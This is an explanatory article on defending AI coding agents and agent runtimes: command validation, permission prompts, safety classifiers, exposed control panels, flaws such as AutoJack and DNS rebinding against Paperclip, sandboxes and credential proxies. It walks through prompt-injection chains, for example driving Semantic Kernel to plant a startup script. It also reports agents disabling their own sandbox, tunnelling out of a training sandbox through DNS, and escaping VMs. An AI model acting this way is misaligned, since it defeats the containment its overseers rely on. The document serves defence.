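Standard utilities have hundreds of options between them, and public catalogues list legitimate programs that attackers can misuse. Trail of Bits therefore calls lists of safe commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed" and recommends sandboxing first, then purpose-built functions with proper checks. Adversa AI puts more weight on analysing the command, because a developer's agent often needs the real project and real access keys, and a sandbox with those in it already holds much of what an attacker wants. The choice depends mainly on whether the agent's working folder is disposable.

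### A safer way to run a program

The following function lets a model search a folder of notes. It applies Trail of Bits' advice on running programs, with some extra checks:

```python
import subprocess

def search_notes(term):
    if not isinstance(term, str) or not 1 <= len(term) <= 100:
        raise ValueError("The term must have 1 to 100 characters")
    if not term.isprintable():
        raise ValueError("The term must not contain control characters")
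    return subprocess.run(
        ["/usr/bin/grep", "-r", "-F", "--", term, "/srv/notes"],
        shell=False, capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10,
    )
```

The developer has fixed the program, its options and the folder, so the model supplies only the search term. Giving the program's full path prevents a substitution like the one Datadog demonstrated with Git. The function passes the arguments as a list without using a shell, so quotation marks and variables in the term have no special meaning. The `-F` option makes `grep` treat the term as literal text instead of a search pattern.

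The two hyphens before the term mark the end of the options, so a search for `--help` finds notes that contain that text instead of printing `grep`'s instructions. Some programs do not follow this convention, so developers need to check how each one behaves.

The right validation depends on the parameter. The hotel search could accept only cities in its own database, which would exclude almost anything an attacker might write. For a file name, the runtime can resolve the full path and check that it lies inside a permitted folder, as Microsoft now does in Semantic Kernel to fix the flaw that let a prompt save files anywhere.

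These checks protect the machine from a malicious search term, but they don't protect the model from instructions planted in the notes. `grep` will return those instructions, and they will enter the next prompt. A purpose-built function also can't make it safe to run a project's tests, because the test files still determine what runs.

### Asking the user

When a runtime cannot determine whether a command is safe, it can ask the user. This works best when the request is obviously out of place. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator rights.

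Nearly all of them (98%) were more willing to approve read-only access. That is generally reasonable, but it helps little against argument injection, where the attacker starts from a program that seems only to read data.

The prompt may also tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on files. A command that runs a project's setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

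People also stop reading approval requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem much less likely to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more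 likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70% against 43%).

The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so actual attention could well be lower.

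*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects or machines, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Figures from ordinary use also suggest inattention, though less directly, since most requests are harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

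Many users remove permission prompts by approving commands in advance. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed every command, and far more allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent because an interpreter can run any code it receives. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

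Anthropic's alternative is a separate classifier that automatically checks each tool call and blocks those that look harmful. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that a tester had approved, and missed six that a tester had caught. The 89% is hard to judge because the announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison.

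Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to evade the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the classifier running. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test shows little about what the classifier added. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

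### Auditing the runtime's own code

Neither a user nor a classifier can stop an action that the runtime never submits for approval. Developers can look for missing approval checks with static analysis, which searches the runtime's source code for risky patterns without running it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested this approach on OpenClaw. The project had published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. The researchers recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. They used the 229 advisories from before April to write new rules for two analysis tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, and then tested the rules on the 217 later ones:

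| Tool | Found with standard rules | Found with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The standard rules did badly because they target conventional web applications, which seldom load skills or build prompts from folder names. The improvement from the new rules is probably smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as found if a tool raised any alert in a file that the fix later changed, so a rule that raises many alerts will sometimes succeed by luck. With the new rules, each tool raised around 3,500 alerts or more on the current OpenClaw code. When a reviewer inspected 50 of them, only six (12%) pointed to the weakness that the rule described. A developer could use the alerts as a list of places to look, but would have to discard most of them. The researchers did not test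 any other agent.

The rules were good at finding flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as a missing check on where a file link leads, for which Semgrep and CodeQL each found 13 of 15. Incomplete blocklists were among the hardest to find. Of 16 such advisories, Semgrep found six and CodeQL eight, because a blocklist with a missing entry looks just like a complete one. Spotting the gap requires knowing what should be on the list, which was also the difficulty with Semantic Kernel's filter.

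Command injection accounted for 30 of the 446 advisories and unsafe file paths for 31. The largest group, with 77, was authorisation bypass, in which OpenClaw carried out requests without properly checking whether the sender was allowed to make them. Validating the parameters does not prevent this, because every value in such a request can be valid.

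## Closing exposed ports and local control interfaces

OpenClaw handles such requests in its gateway, the part of the program that connects the model to the user's tools, accounts and messaging apps. The gateway also serves a control panel, a web page where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) points out that anyone who takes over the gateway can reach every component it connects.

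An attacker who finds a control panel without a working login doesn't need to exploit a software bug. MITRE (2026) describes a security researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet in January 2026. The researcher read the credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, then used the chat page to make the agent run its skills, which led to root access (full administrator rights) inside the agent's container.

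### Who can connect

A program that accepts connections listens on a numbered port at one or more of the machine's network addresses. OpenClaw uses port 18789. On Linux, the command `ss -ltn` lists the listening ports, and OpenClaw could appear in either of these forms:

```
127.0.0.1:18789     only programs on this machine can connect
0.0.0.0:18789       any machine that can reach this one can connect
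```

The address 127.0.0.1, called localhost or loopback, can be reached only from inside the machine. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. A home router normally blocks connections from the internet to a laptop, but other devices in the house can still connect. A rented cloud server usually has a public address, so anyone can connect unless a firewall blocks the port.

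Two companies that scan the internet disagree about which addresses OpenClaw listens on by default. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* says it listens on all addresses, while Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* says only localhost. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, attributes exposure to cloud installations, deliberate choices by users and mistakes in configuring Docker containers. Docker may explain part of the disagreement, because it normally publishes a container's port on all of the machine's addresses unless the user specifies one. Administrators should therefore check which addresses OpenClaw is actually listening on instead of relying on the documented default.

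### Counting exposed agents

Scanners count exposed agents by sending ordinary requests to addresses across the internet and looking for responses typical of the product. On 31 January 2026, Censys found 21,639 OpenClaw panels by searching web page titles for the program's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. It searched only for those names, so it would have missed any panel that already showed the name OpenClaw.

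In February, SecurityScorecard found 24,034 OpenClaw instances by title and 40,214 by icon. Of these, 23,505 showed an active control panel. The company's headline figure of about 42,900 counts internet addresses, not instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported an earlier snapshot of 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses.

The number of exposed systems usually falls after the first scan for a flaw, as owners install updates. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, says OpenClaw's numbers rose instead because so many people were installing it. Later figures come from Censys' annual report, as described by Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, and by Sabin (2026), in *Companies are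 building with AI — and exposing new security risks*:

| Date in 2026 | Exposed OpenClaw systems | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 panels | Censys, in Pogorelec |
| 31 January | 21,639 panels | Censys |
| February | About 42,900 addresses | SecurityScorecard |
| 7 April | 85,478 panels | Censys, in Pogorelec |
| July | More than 54,000 panels | Censys, in Sabin |

The drop after April could mean that owners closed their panels or stopped using OpenClaw, but it could also reflect Censys' revisions to its methods. Censys put the number of addresses exposing any AI tool at over 294,000 in a July preview and at 267,915 in its final report. *ASTELD* repeats an estimate of more than 500,000 OpenClaw instances in late March, nearly six times Censys' highest count for OpenClaw.

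### What a scan can show

A scan shows that something at an address responded like OpenClaw, but not necessarily whether an attacker could get in. Most of the panels that Censys found in January still required a secret token. SecurityScorecard flagged about 15,200 addresses, or 35.4%, as vulnerable to remote code execution, compared with 63% of installations in the earlier snapshot. The company also inferred from the titles that most instances were out of date, because 78% still used a name that predated the security fixes of 29 January. That is reasonable evidence of an old version, but it doesn't show that an attack would work.

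SecurityScorecard also links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier breaches, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller numbers of instances and addresses it reports finding.

The most widely exposed AI product in Censys' report is n8n, a workflow automation program. Of the n8n servers that disclose their version, 76.1% run one affected by at least one critical flaw. Sabin notes that the findings do not establish whether attackers could exploit those servers, since that can also depend on the configuration. Scans also miss systems, including every agent that listens only on localhost and many that people reach through a private tunnel.

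In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the protocol's opening message to 28,715 addresses and ports that search engines had matched to MCP. Only 7,973 replied as a working MCP server would. Of those, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any login. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records.

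In April 2026, Censys requested lists of tools from MCP servers without running any of the tools. Its report, *MCP Servers on the Internet*, counts 12,520 services, about 90 of which listed a tool with a name such as "run command". An attacker could use a working tool of this kind to run code without exploiting a vulnerability. But a tool's name does not prove that it works, and Censys concluded that one server, which appeared to be leaking a company's production keys, was probably a decoy.

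### AutoJack

Moving a control interface to localhost removes it from these counts, but a web page may still be able to reach it through the user's browser. SecurityScorecard describes an OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that gave an attacker the user's token and full control of the agent if the user clicked a malicious link, even when the agent listened only on localhost. OpenClaw's developers fixed it on 29 January. Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing access, later found another way for a website to take over a local OpenClaw agent. The developers fixed that flaw within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25, according to Digital IT News' *Oasis Security Uncovers Critical OpenClaw Vulnerability*.

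Microsoft published the AutoJack attack on AutoGen Studio in June 2026. It used an agent that summarises web pages. The agent opened a malicious page, which reached AutoGen Studio through a local MCP interface. The attack worked because AutoGen Studio's developers had made three wrong assumptions.

A web page could connect to AutoGen Studio through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the page and the server can exchange messages. When a page opens a WebSocket, the browser reports the page's origin, meaning the site it came from. AutoGen Studio accepted only local origins, on the assumption that they were trustworthy. If a developer opened a malicious site in an ordinary browser tab, the browser would report that site's origin and AutoGen Studio would refuse the connection.

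Microsoft says this origin check fails against a browsing agent because the agent's browser runs on the developer's machine, and anything it loads inherits the machine's local identity. That explanation is incomplete because a browser normally reports the page's own site as the origin, whether a person or an agent is using it. Microsoft ran the demonstration on a single workstation, and a test page served from that workstation would have had a local origin. An origin check is still a weak defence against agents, because programs other than browsers can report any origin, and a script that an agent runs could report a local one.

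The developers also assumed that another part of the program would check the login. AutoGen Studio can require users to sign in, for example with a GitHub account, and shared code checks this before passing requests on. That code skipped the MCP interface because the interface was supposed to do its own check, but nobody had written that check. Turning on the login would have protected most of the program but left the MCP interface open.

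Local control interfaces can let the caller name the program to start. AutoGen Studio, which starts local MCP servers, took the program's name and arguments from the connection request and didn't check that they belonged to an MCP server.

### The AutoJack fix

AutoGen Studio's developers removed the MCP interface from the list of paths that skip the shared login check. They also stopped accepting launch parameters in the WebSocket request. A caller now submits the parameters in a separate request, and AutoGen Studio stores them under a random session identifier. The WebSocket request can refer only to that identifier, and AutoGen Studio rejects any it doesn't recognise.

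These changes stop a page from starting a program with a single connection. However, a caller can still name the program in the separate request, so the fix relies heavily on the login check. Users can run AutoGen Studio with logins turned off, which is a good reason to follow Microsoft's further advice to restrict which programs it can start.

The flaw never reached a published package. Microsoft inspected the current release on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and found it did not contain the MCP interface. Only people who built AutoGen Studio from its development code before the fix were exposed, and they need a build from commit b047730 or later.

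### Paperclip's two modes

Installed copies of Paperclip, an open-source program for running teams of agents, had comparable flaws. Paperclip groups agents into "companies", and each agent's configuration can name a command to run on the server. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes how researchers at Oasis Security found ways to run commands in both of Paperclip's deployment modes.

In "authenticated" mode, users sign in over a network. By default, anyone could register without confirming an email address, then request a long-lasting access key and approve the request themselves. Only an administrator could create a company, but anyone with such a key could import one from a file. An attacker could therefore import a company containing an agent set to run a command of their choice, then start the agent. Rapid7 notes that the attack took six requests and needed no existing credentials.

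Paperclip's developers fixed this flaw in version 2026.416.0 by requiring administrator rights to import a new company. The security firm Field Effect reports that this version was released on 16 April and that a ready-made attack is available in Metasploit, a widely used testing toolkit.

In "local trusted" mode, the default for developers, Paperclip listened only on localhost and treated every request as coming from an administrator. An attacker could get around the localhost restriction with DNS rebinding, which exploits how browsers tell websites apart. A browser prevents one site from freely reading another's data, but it identifies a site mainly by its domain name, and the domain's owner chooses which addresses that name points to.

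Layani describes an attacker who gives a domain name two addresses, the attacker's own server and 127.0.0.1. The browser loads a page from the attacker's server, which then goes offline. When the page sends another request to the same name, the browser tries the second address and reaches Paperclip on the victim's machine. The browser treats both addresses as the same site, so the page can import and start an agent. The victim only has to open the page, and no AI agent needs to be browsing.

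A rebound request still carries the attacker's site name in its Host header, the field that identifies the site the browser is requesting. Paperclip now rejects requests with unfamiliar names in that field. NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail* lists versions before 0.3.1 as vulnerable, while Field Effect says all three Paperclip flaws reported by Oasis were fixed in 2026.416.0, so the simplest course is to install the newest release.

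The remaining flaw resembled AutoJack's missing login check. Paperclip let requests without a login through and relied on the code for each path to reject them. Developers had forgotten the check on several paths, one of which revealed the program's version and deployment mode to users who had not logged in.

### Repairing the assumptions

Each of the practices that Microsoft, SecurityScorecard and Oasis recommend corrects a particular assumption, and each leaves something uncovered:

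| Practice | Assumption it corrects | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Listen on localhost and block the port at the firewall | Strangers will not find the interface | Requests from a browser or agent on the same machine |
| Require a login on every path | Local requests are trustworthy, or another layer checks the login | An attacker with a stolen token |
| Put an authenticated proxy in front | Another layer checks the login | Connections that go around the proxy |
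| Check the origin and Host header | Requests to localhost come from local software | Programs that send false values |
| Store launch parameters on the server | The caller may name the program when connecting | Anyone allowed to store parameters |
| Allow only listed programs as MCP servers | The caller may name any program | Listed programs with dangerous arguments |

Requiring a login on every path is the most effective measure because it works wherever the request comes from. Developers can enforce this reliably by having the program refuse every request without a login, except on a short list of public paths. As with other allowlists, developers soon notice if they leave a path off the list, whereas a forgotten check in Paperclip left a path open without anyone noticing.

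An authenticated proxy is a separate program that checks the login on each request before passing it on. It helps administrators who can't change the agent software, and it covers paths its developers forgot to protect. But it would not have stopped AutoJack by itself, because the malicious page connected straight to the local port. Microsoft's firewall rule wouldn't have stopped the attack either, because the rule blocks only traffic from other machines. The agent must not be able to reach the port directly, which is one reason Microsoft advises against running AutoGen Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses untrusted pages.

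Many local MCP servers are Python or JavaScript files, so an administrator who allowlists them should specify both the interpreter and its exact arguments, including the full path of the server's file.

Owners who need to reach an agent remotely can use a private tunnel instead of opening the port. OpenClaw's documentation recommends SSH, the standard tool for encrypted remote access. But a tunnel can expose an agent if its owner makes the far end public. Censys found an MCP server, apparently running on someone's personal laptop, that advertised tools for using the command line and reading the clipboard. It was reachable through an address of the tunnel service Tailscale.

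Closing a port does not cancel keys that an attacker has already copied, so SecurityScorecard advises owners of exposed OpenClaw instances to replace all their keys and check the access logs for unauthorised activity.

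## Isolating the agent with sandboxes, accounts and network limits

Closing ports and requiring logins keeps outsiders from connecting to the runtime, but attackers can still plant instructions in material that the agent fetches. Filters on the model's output can also fail, as Semantic Kernel's did. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes another filter failure, in a library that turned questions about data into Python code, and concludes that developers need a sandbox to contain code that gets past the filters.

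A sandbox can be anything from a few rules in the runtime to a second computer. Sandboxes differ in what enforces their limits and in what the agent still shares with the rest of the machine. The enforcement mechanism matters because an attacker who defeats it escapes the sandbox.

### Boundaries on a shared kernel

The runtime's own permission check is the weakest boundary because nothing outside the runtime enforces it and it covers only the tool call. Once the runtime starts a test runner, for example, the tests can open any file the developer can.

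An operating-system process sandbox enforces its limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can open a file or network connection only by making a system call to the kernel. Before a command starts, the runtime gives the kernel a list of permitted folders and addresses. The kernel then blocks that process and its children from accessing any others. Linux provides this through Landlock, and macOS through Seatbelt. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among those that don't give the agent its own kernel.

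A sandbox may need to be turned on, because most agents leave theirs off by default, according to McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos. The agent must also be unable to change the setting. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that agents in DeepSeek Harness, a tool for running coding agents, could turn off their own sandbox until DeepSeek fixed the flaw in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose limits, once applied, last for the life of the process. The runtime must also sandbox every process it starts. The agents affected by GitSpawn ran Git outside the sandbox.

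A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. Container software usually adds a system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, that blocks calls ordinary programs rarely need. The remaining calls still go to the host's kernel, which is why *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) rates containers as less isolated than virtual machines.

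Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw dating from 2017, let an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read and use that to take over the machine. Containers on one host share those copies, so an attacker in one container could affect the others. The main version of Linux was fixed on 1 April 2026. At the end of that month, the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) urged administrators to patch container hosts as soon as possible. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* lists containerised AI agents with shell access among the systems at risk and says that a system-call filter helped only with a custom profile.

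### Boundaries with a separate kernel

A user-space kernel is a substitute kernel that sits between a program and the host's real one. In gVisor, the best-known example, the Sentry component intercepts every system call. According to Docker, the Sentry handles files, memory and networking with its own code and makes only a few restricted requests to the host. An attacker can therefore reach far less of the host's kernel, although the sandbox still runs on it.

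A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. A micro-VM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud, simulates a network card and a disk but leaves out USB and graphics hardware, so its code gives an attacker less to exploit. Someone who exploits the kernel inside the micro-VM controls only that machine and needs another flaw, in Firecracker itself, to reach the host. E2B, which sells Firecracker sandboxes for agents, gives this as the reason Copy Fail could not reach its hosts. E2B has a commercial interest in this claim, but it follows from the design. Virtual machines have flaws too and need prompt patching. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes AI agents escaping from them.

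A separate computer shares no kernel, memory or disk with the user's computer, but the two may still be on the same network, and the agent may still be signed in to the user's accounts.

Microsoft is adding much of this range to Windows. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process isolation for coding agents, which need quick responses, and separate Windows sessions for longer jobs. Micro-VMs are on the roadmap. Companies can also rent a disposable PC in Microsoft's cloud for each agent.

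This ordering from weak to strong is based on how the boundaries work and has had little direct testing. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on the same benchmark. One benchmark in the review gave models containers with deliberate weaknesses, including configuration mistakes, and capable models found and exploited the weaknesses. A carelessly configured container may therefore be much weaker than its type suggests.

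### What isolation costs

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, timed a trivial command on one workstation, first in their own process sandbox, which Wang's company develops, and then in Docker. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed runc, the low-level program that creates containers for Docker and similar software. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) measured how long Firecracker took from a request until the software inside the micro-VM was ready. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports the overhead gVisor adds while an agent is running.

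| Boundary | Enforced by | Still shared | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The agent runtime | Everything the user can reach | No measurement |
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel | The kernel and all permitted files | About 5 ms per start (Wang and Zheng) |
| Container with system-call filter | The host's kernel | The kernel | About 65 ms for runc alone (*Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines*); about 260 ms through Docker (Wang and Zheng) |
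| User-space kernel | A substitute kernel | The host's kernel, through a few restricted calls | 2–5 ms per new connection; file reads 20–40% slower (*Caging the Agents*) |
| Micro-VM | Virtual machine software and the processor | The physical machine | 94 ms per start, or 30 ms if configured in advance (*WebAssembly and Unikernels*) |
| Separate computer | Physical separation | The network and any shared accounts | The price and upkeep of the computer |

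These figures come from different machines and cover different steps, so they don't show that a micro-VM starts faster than a container. Docker's time covers the whole command, including setting up the container's files, while runc's covers only part of that work.

The delays matter most if the runtime creates a new sandbox for every command. The coding session that Sysdig recorded ran five commands in ten seconds. Five new Docker containers would have added about 1.3 seconds, and five process sandboxes about 25 milliseconds. A runtime that keeps one container open for the session has this delay only once. *Caging the Agents* puts the wait for each model reply at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, which makes most of these delays hard to notice.

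Loading the software a script needs, such as the Python data analysis package pandas, can take longer than creating the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that starts each sandbox from a saved copy of memory in which the packages the script is likely to need are already loaded. In tests on 15,000 scripts, this shortened both startup and total running time.

For an individual developer, the inconvenience probably matters more than the milliseconds of delay. Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Users complained about having to set up their tools again and move files in and out. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university contacts, and treats the result as an informal signal.

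### A sandbox undone by its file-transfer helper

Moving files in and out of a sandbox also creates a security problem, because the program that moves them has to work on both sides of the boundary. The Semantic Kernel flaw that let an injected prompt save files anywhere on the machine was in such a program.

Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs the model's Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, with its own files. The agent runs on another machine, the host. Two helper functions on the host upload files to the sandbox and download files from it. In the .NET edition, the developers had accidentally labeled the download function as a tool the model could call, so the model could choose where on the host the function saved a file.

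Microsoft describes an attack on this flaw, CVE-2026-25592, that uses both of the model's tools. An injected prompt first makes the model run code that creates a script inside the cloud sandbox, where the script can't harm the host. The prompt then makes the model call the download function to save the script in the host's Windows Startup folder, whose contents run at sign-in. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the sandbox itself.

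In both the .NET and Python editions, the upload function accepted files from any location on the host, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy a private key into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read it.

Version 1.71.0 of the .NET edition removes the label from the download function, so the model can no longer call it as a tool. This is enough to break the attack, and developers can still call the function from their own code. The maintainers also added a check that the file's destination is in a permitted folder, and an optional check on uploads. A sandbox review should therefore include every tool that runs outside the sandbox on the agent's behalf.

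### Accounts, files, credentials and connections

A sandbox determines how hard it is for an agent to escape. Administrators also have to decide what the agent can reach from inside it, which they control mainly through four limits.

An agent with a separate account doesn't inherit the permissions of the person who started it. *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises running OpenClaw under the least privileged account that can do the job. Such an account can open only the files someone has shared with it. A separate account also makes records clearer. In the new Windows sessions, for example, Windows attributes the agent's actions to the agent's account instead of the user's.

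Read-only files stop the attacker's code from changing programs or settings that will be used later. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source system that runs each coding job in a micro-VM with a read-only system disk. Anything the agent writes to that disk is kept only in memory and disappears when the job ends. The agent gets a writable copy of the project, without its Git folder or any files that normally hold credentials.

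Credentials are harder to limit because the agent needs them. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the real key, give the agent a placeholder, and swap in the key when it forwards the agent's requests. An attacker's code running in the sandbox then can't copy the key. But McKerchar warns that a compromised agent could send a request to the attacker's server, and a proxy that doesn't check the destination would include the real key. Ghosh's proxy prevents this by tying each key to particular hosts and inserting it in only one field of the request. It also removes the key from any response that repeats it. Keys that expire quickly reduce the damage if one leaks.

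The fourth limit is an allowlist of outbound addresses, so that the agent can reach its model and a package registry but not the attacker's server. Ghosh lists several ways around a simple allowlist. DNS lookups, which translate domain names into addresses, can carry messages. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent had used them to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox, because the network filter did not cover them. A permitted domain name can also resolve to a private address inside the company, or its address can change after the check, as in the attack on Paperclip. An encrypted connection can also be opened under one site's name and then carry a request for another.

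Tracekit Box deals with these by giving the micro-VM no network card. Every connection must go through a proxy on the host, which looks up the hostname itself, refuses private addresses and connects only to the address it has checked. If the agent asks for an unlisted host, a person has two minutes to approve it. Ghosh acknowledges that the system controls which hosts the agent contacts but not what it sends them. Some permitted services, such as the one that supplies Go packages, fetch content for a caller and could pass data to someone else.

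### One compromised agent, limit by limit

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests, and a test file contains an attacker's code. The developer's home folder holds an SSH key for the company's servers. The agent also has a token, which it needs to push its finished work to the project's repository. The attacker wants to send both secrets to a server of their own, get their code to run again later, and push a malicious change. The table shows whether each attempt succeeds with one limit in place, and then with all four:

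| Limit | Steal the SSH key | Steal the token | Run again later | Push a malicious change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate account | No | Yes | Only as the agent's account or through project files | Yes |
| Read-only files outside the project | Yes | Yes | Only through project files | Yes |
| Token held by a proxy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outbound allowlist | Only through a listed host | Only through a listed host | Yes | Yes |
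| All four | No | No | Only through project files | Yes |

This assumes that the limits work as intended and the attacker has no kernel flaw to exploit. A micro-VM or a separate computer would protect the developer's machine even if the attacker had one, but would not change the last row.

The attacker's code can still alter a build script in the project, which the developer may later run from their own account, outside the sandbox. Tracekit Box returns the agent's work as a patch, a list of changes, and accepts or rejects each file individually before updating the real project. Sensitive files need the user's explicit consent. A malicious change can still get through if nobody notices that it is malicious.

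### Misuse of access the agent needs

In every row of the table, the attacker can push a malicious change because pushing changes is part of the agent's job. This is the main objection to relying on sandboxes, and both McKerchar and Help Net Security raise it. They are right, so the access an agent needs calls for other measures.

The simplest measure is to give the agent less access. The token in the example could be limited to one repository and to a branch that a person reviews before merging. The attacker could then still propose a malicious change, but couldn't get it into the product without the reviewer's approval. Nono narrows access further by giving each tool call its own permissions and a stand-in key, so that a tool for reading issues can't push code.

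McKerchar also recommends sealed tools. The model chooses a function and its parameters, and a separate process holds the credential and makes the request in a fixed form. The agent can't change the address or add to the request. However, developers have to write a definition for every service, and the agent can't try unfamiliar ones. McKerchar found no single project that provided the whole arrangement, and suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive services. A compromised agent can still call a sealed tool for a bad purpose, so permissions and human approval still matter.

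Another approach is to divide the task into stages. Wang and Zheng let a developer run each stage in its own sandbox, so that the stage reading a private file has no network access and the stage with network access can't open the file. The stages share only a channel for passing data. This works well if the developer divides the task sensibly, but that data can still include something private or a planted instruction. Many useful tasks also need private data and outside contact in the same step.

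### Three sets of advice

Microsoft, IMDA and the security company CrowdStrike have each published advice that combines these measures. Microsoft and IMDA wrote theirs for OpenClaw. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the company contains agents it uses for security testing, including finding vulnerabilities and practising attacks.

All three assume that an attacker will sometimes control the agent. They keep it off everyday computers, give it its own limited credentials, restrict its outbound connections and plan to restore a clean system. IMDA drew on Microsoft's experience and cites its guidance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent recommendations would be.

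Microsoft suggests that the right decision for most organisations may be not to deploy OpenClaw. It advises companies that do to keep it on a dedicated machine with its own accounts, give it only data that isn't sensitive, and reinstall it regularly. Backing up only OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves the agent's working state without its credentials. That state can include instructions an attacker planted, so Microsoft also advises reviewing it for unexpected rules. The main drawback of this advice is that it makes OpenClaw less useful, because people install it to deal with their own mail and calendar, and it wouldn't have access to either.

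IMDA is more willing to see OpenClaw in use, and says users should decide deliberately how to balance safety and helpfulness. It recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything. It also recommends using a proxy to insert credentials and keeping safety controls, including the off switch and the outbound rules, in a system the agent can't modify. Building and maintaining all this is realistic for a company but less so for a person with one laptop. IMDA warns that containers and virtual machines alone may not isolate an agent well enough, but the reason it gives, that containers share the host's kernel, doesn't apply to virtual machines.

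CrowdStrike's design has seven layers, though some may be inactive in a given experiment:

1. an isolated network that blocks outbound traffic except to listed destinations
2. a dedicated virtual machine
3. containers with system-call filtering
4. a process sandbox, with a proxy that adds credentials
5. checks on MCP tool calls
6. checks on shell commands, with human approval for sensitive ones
7. limits on time, spending and the number of requests

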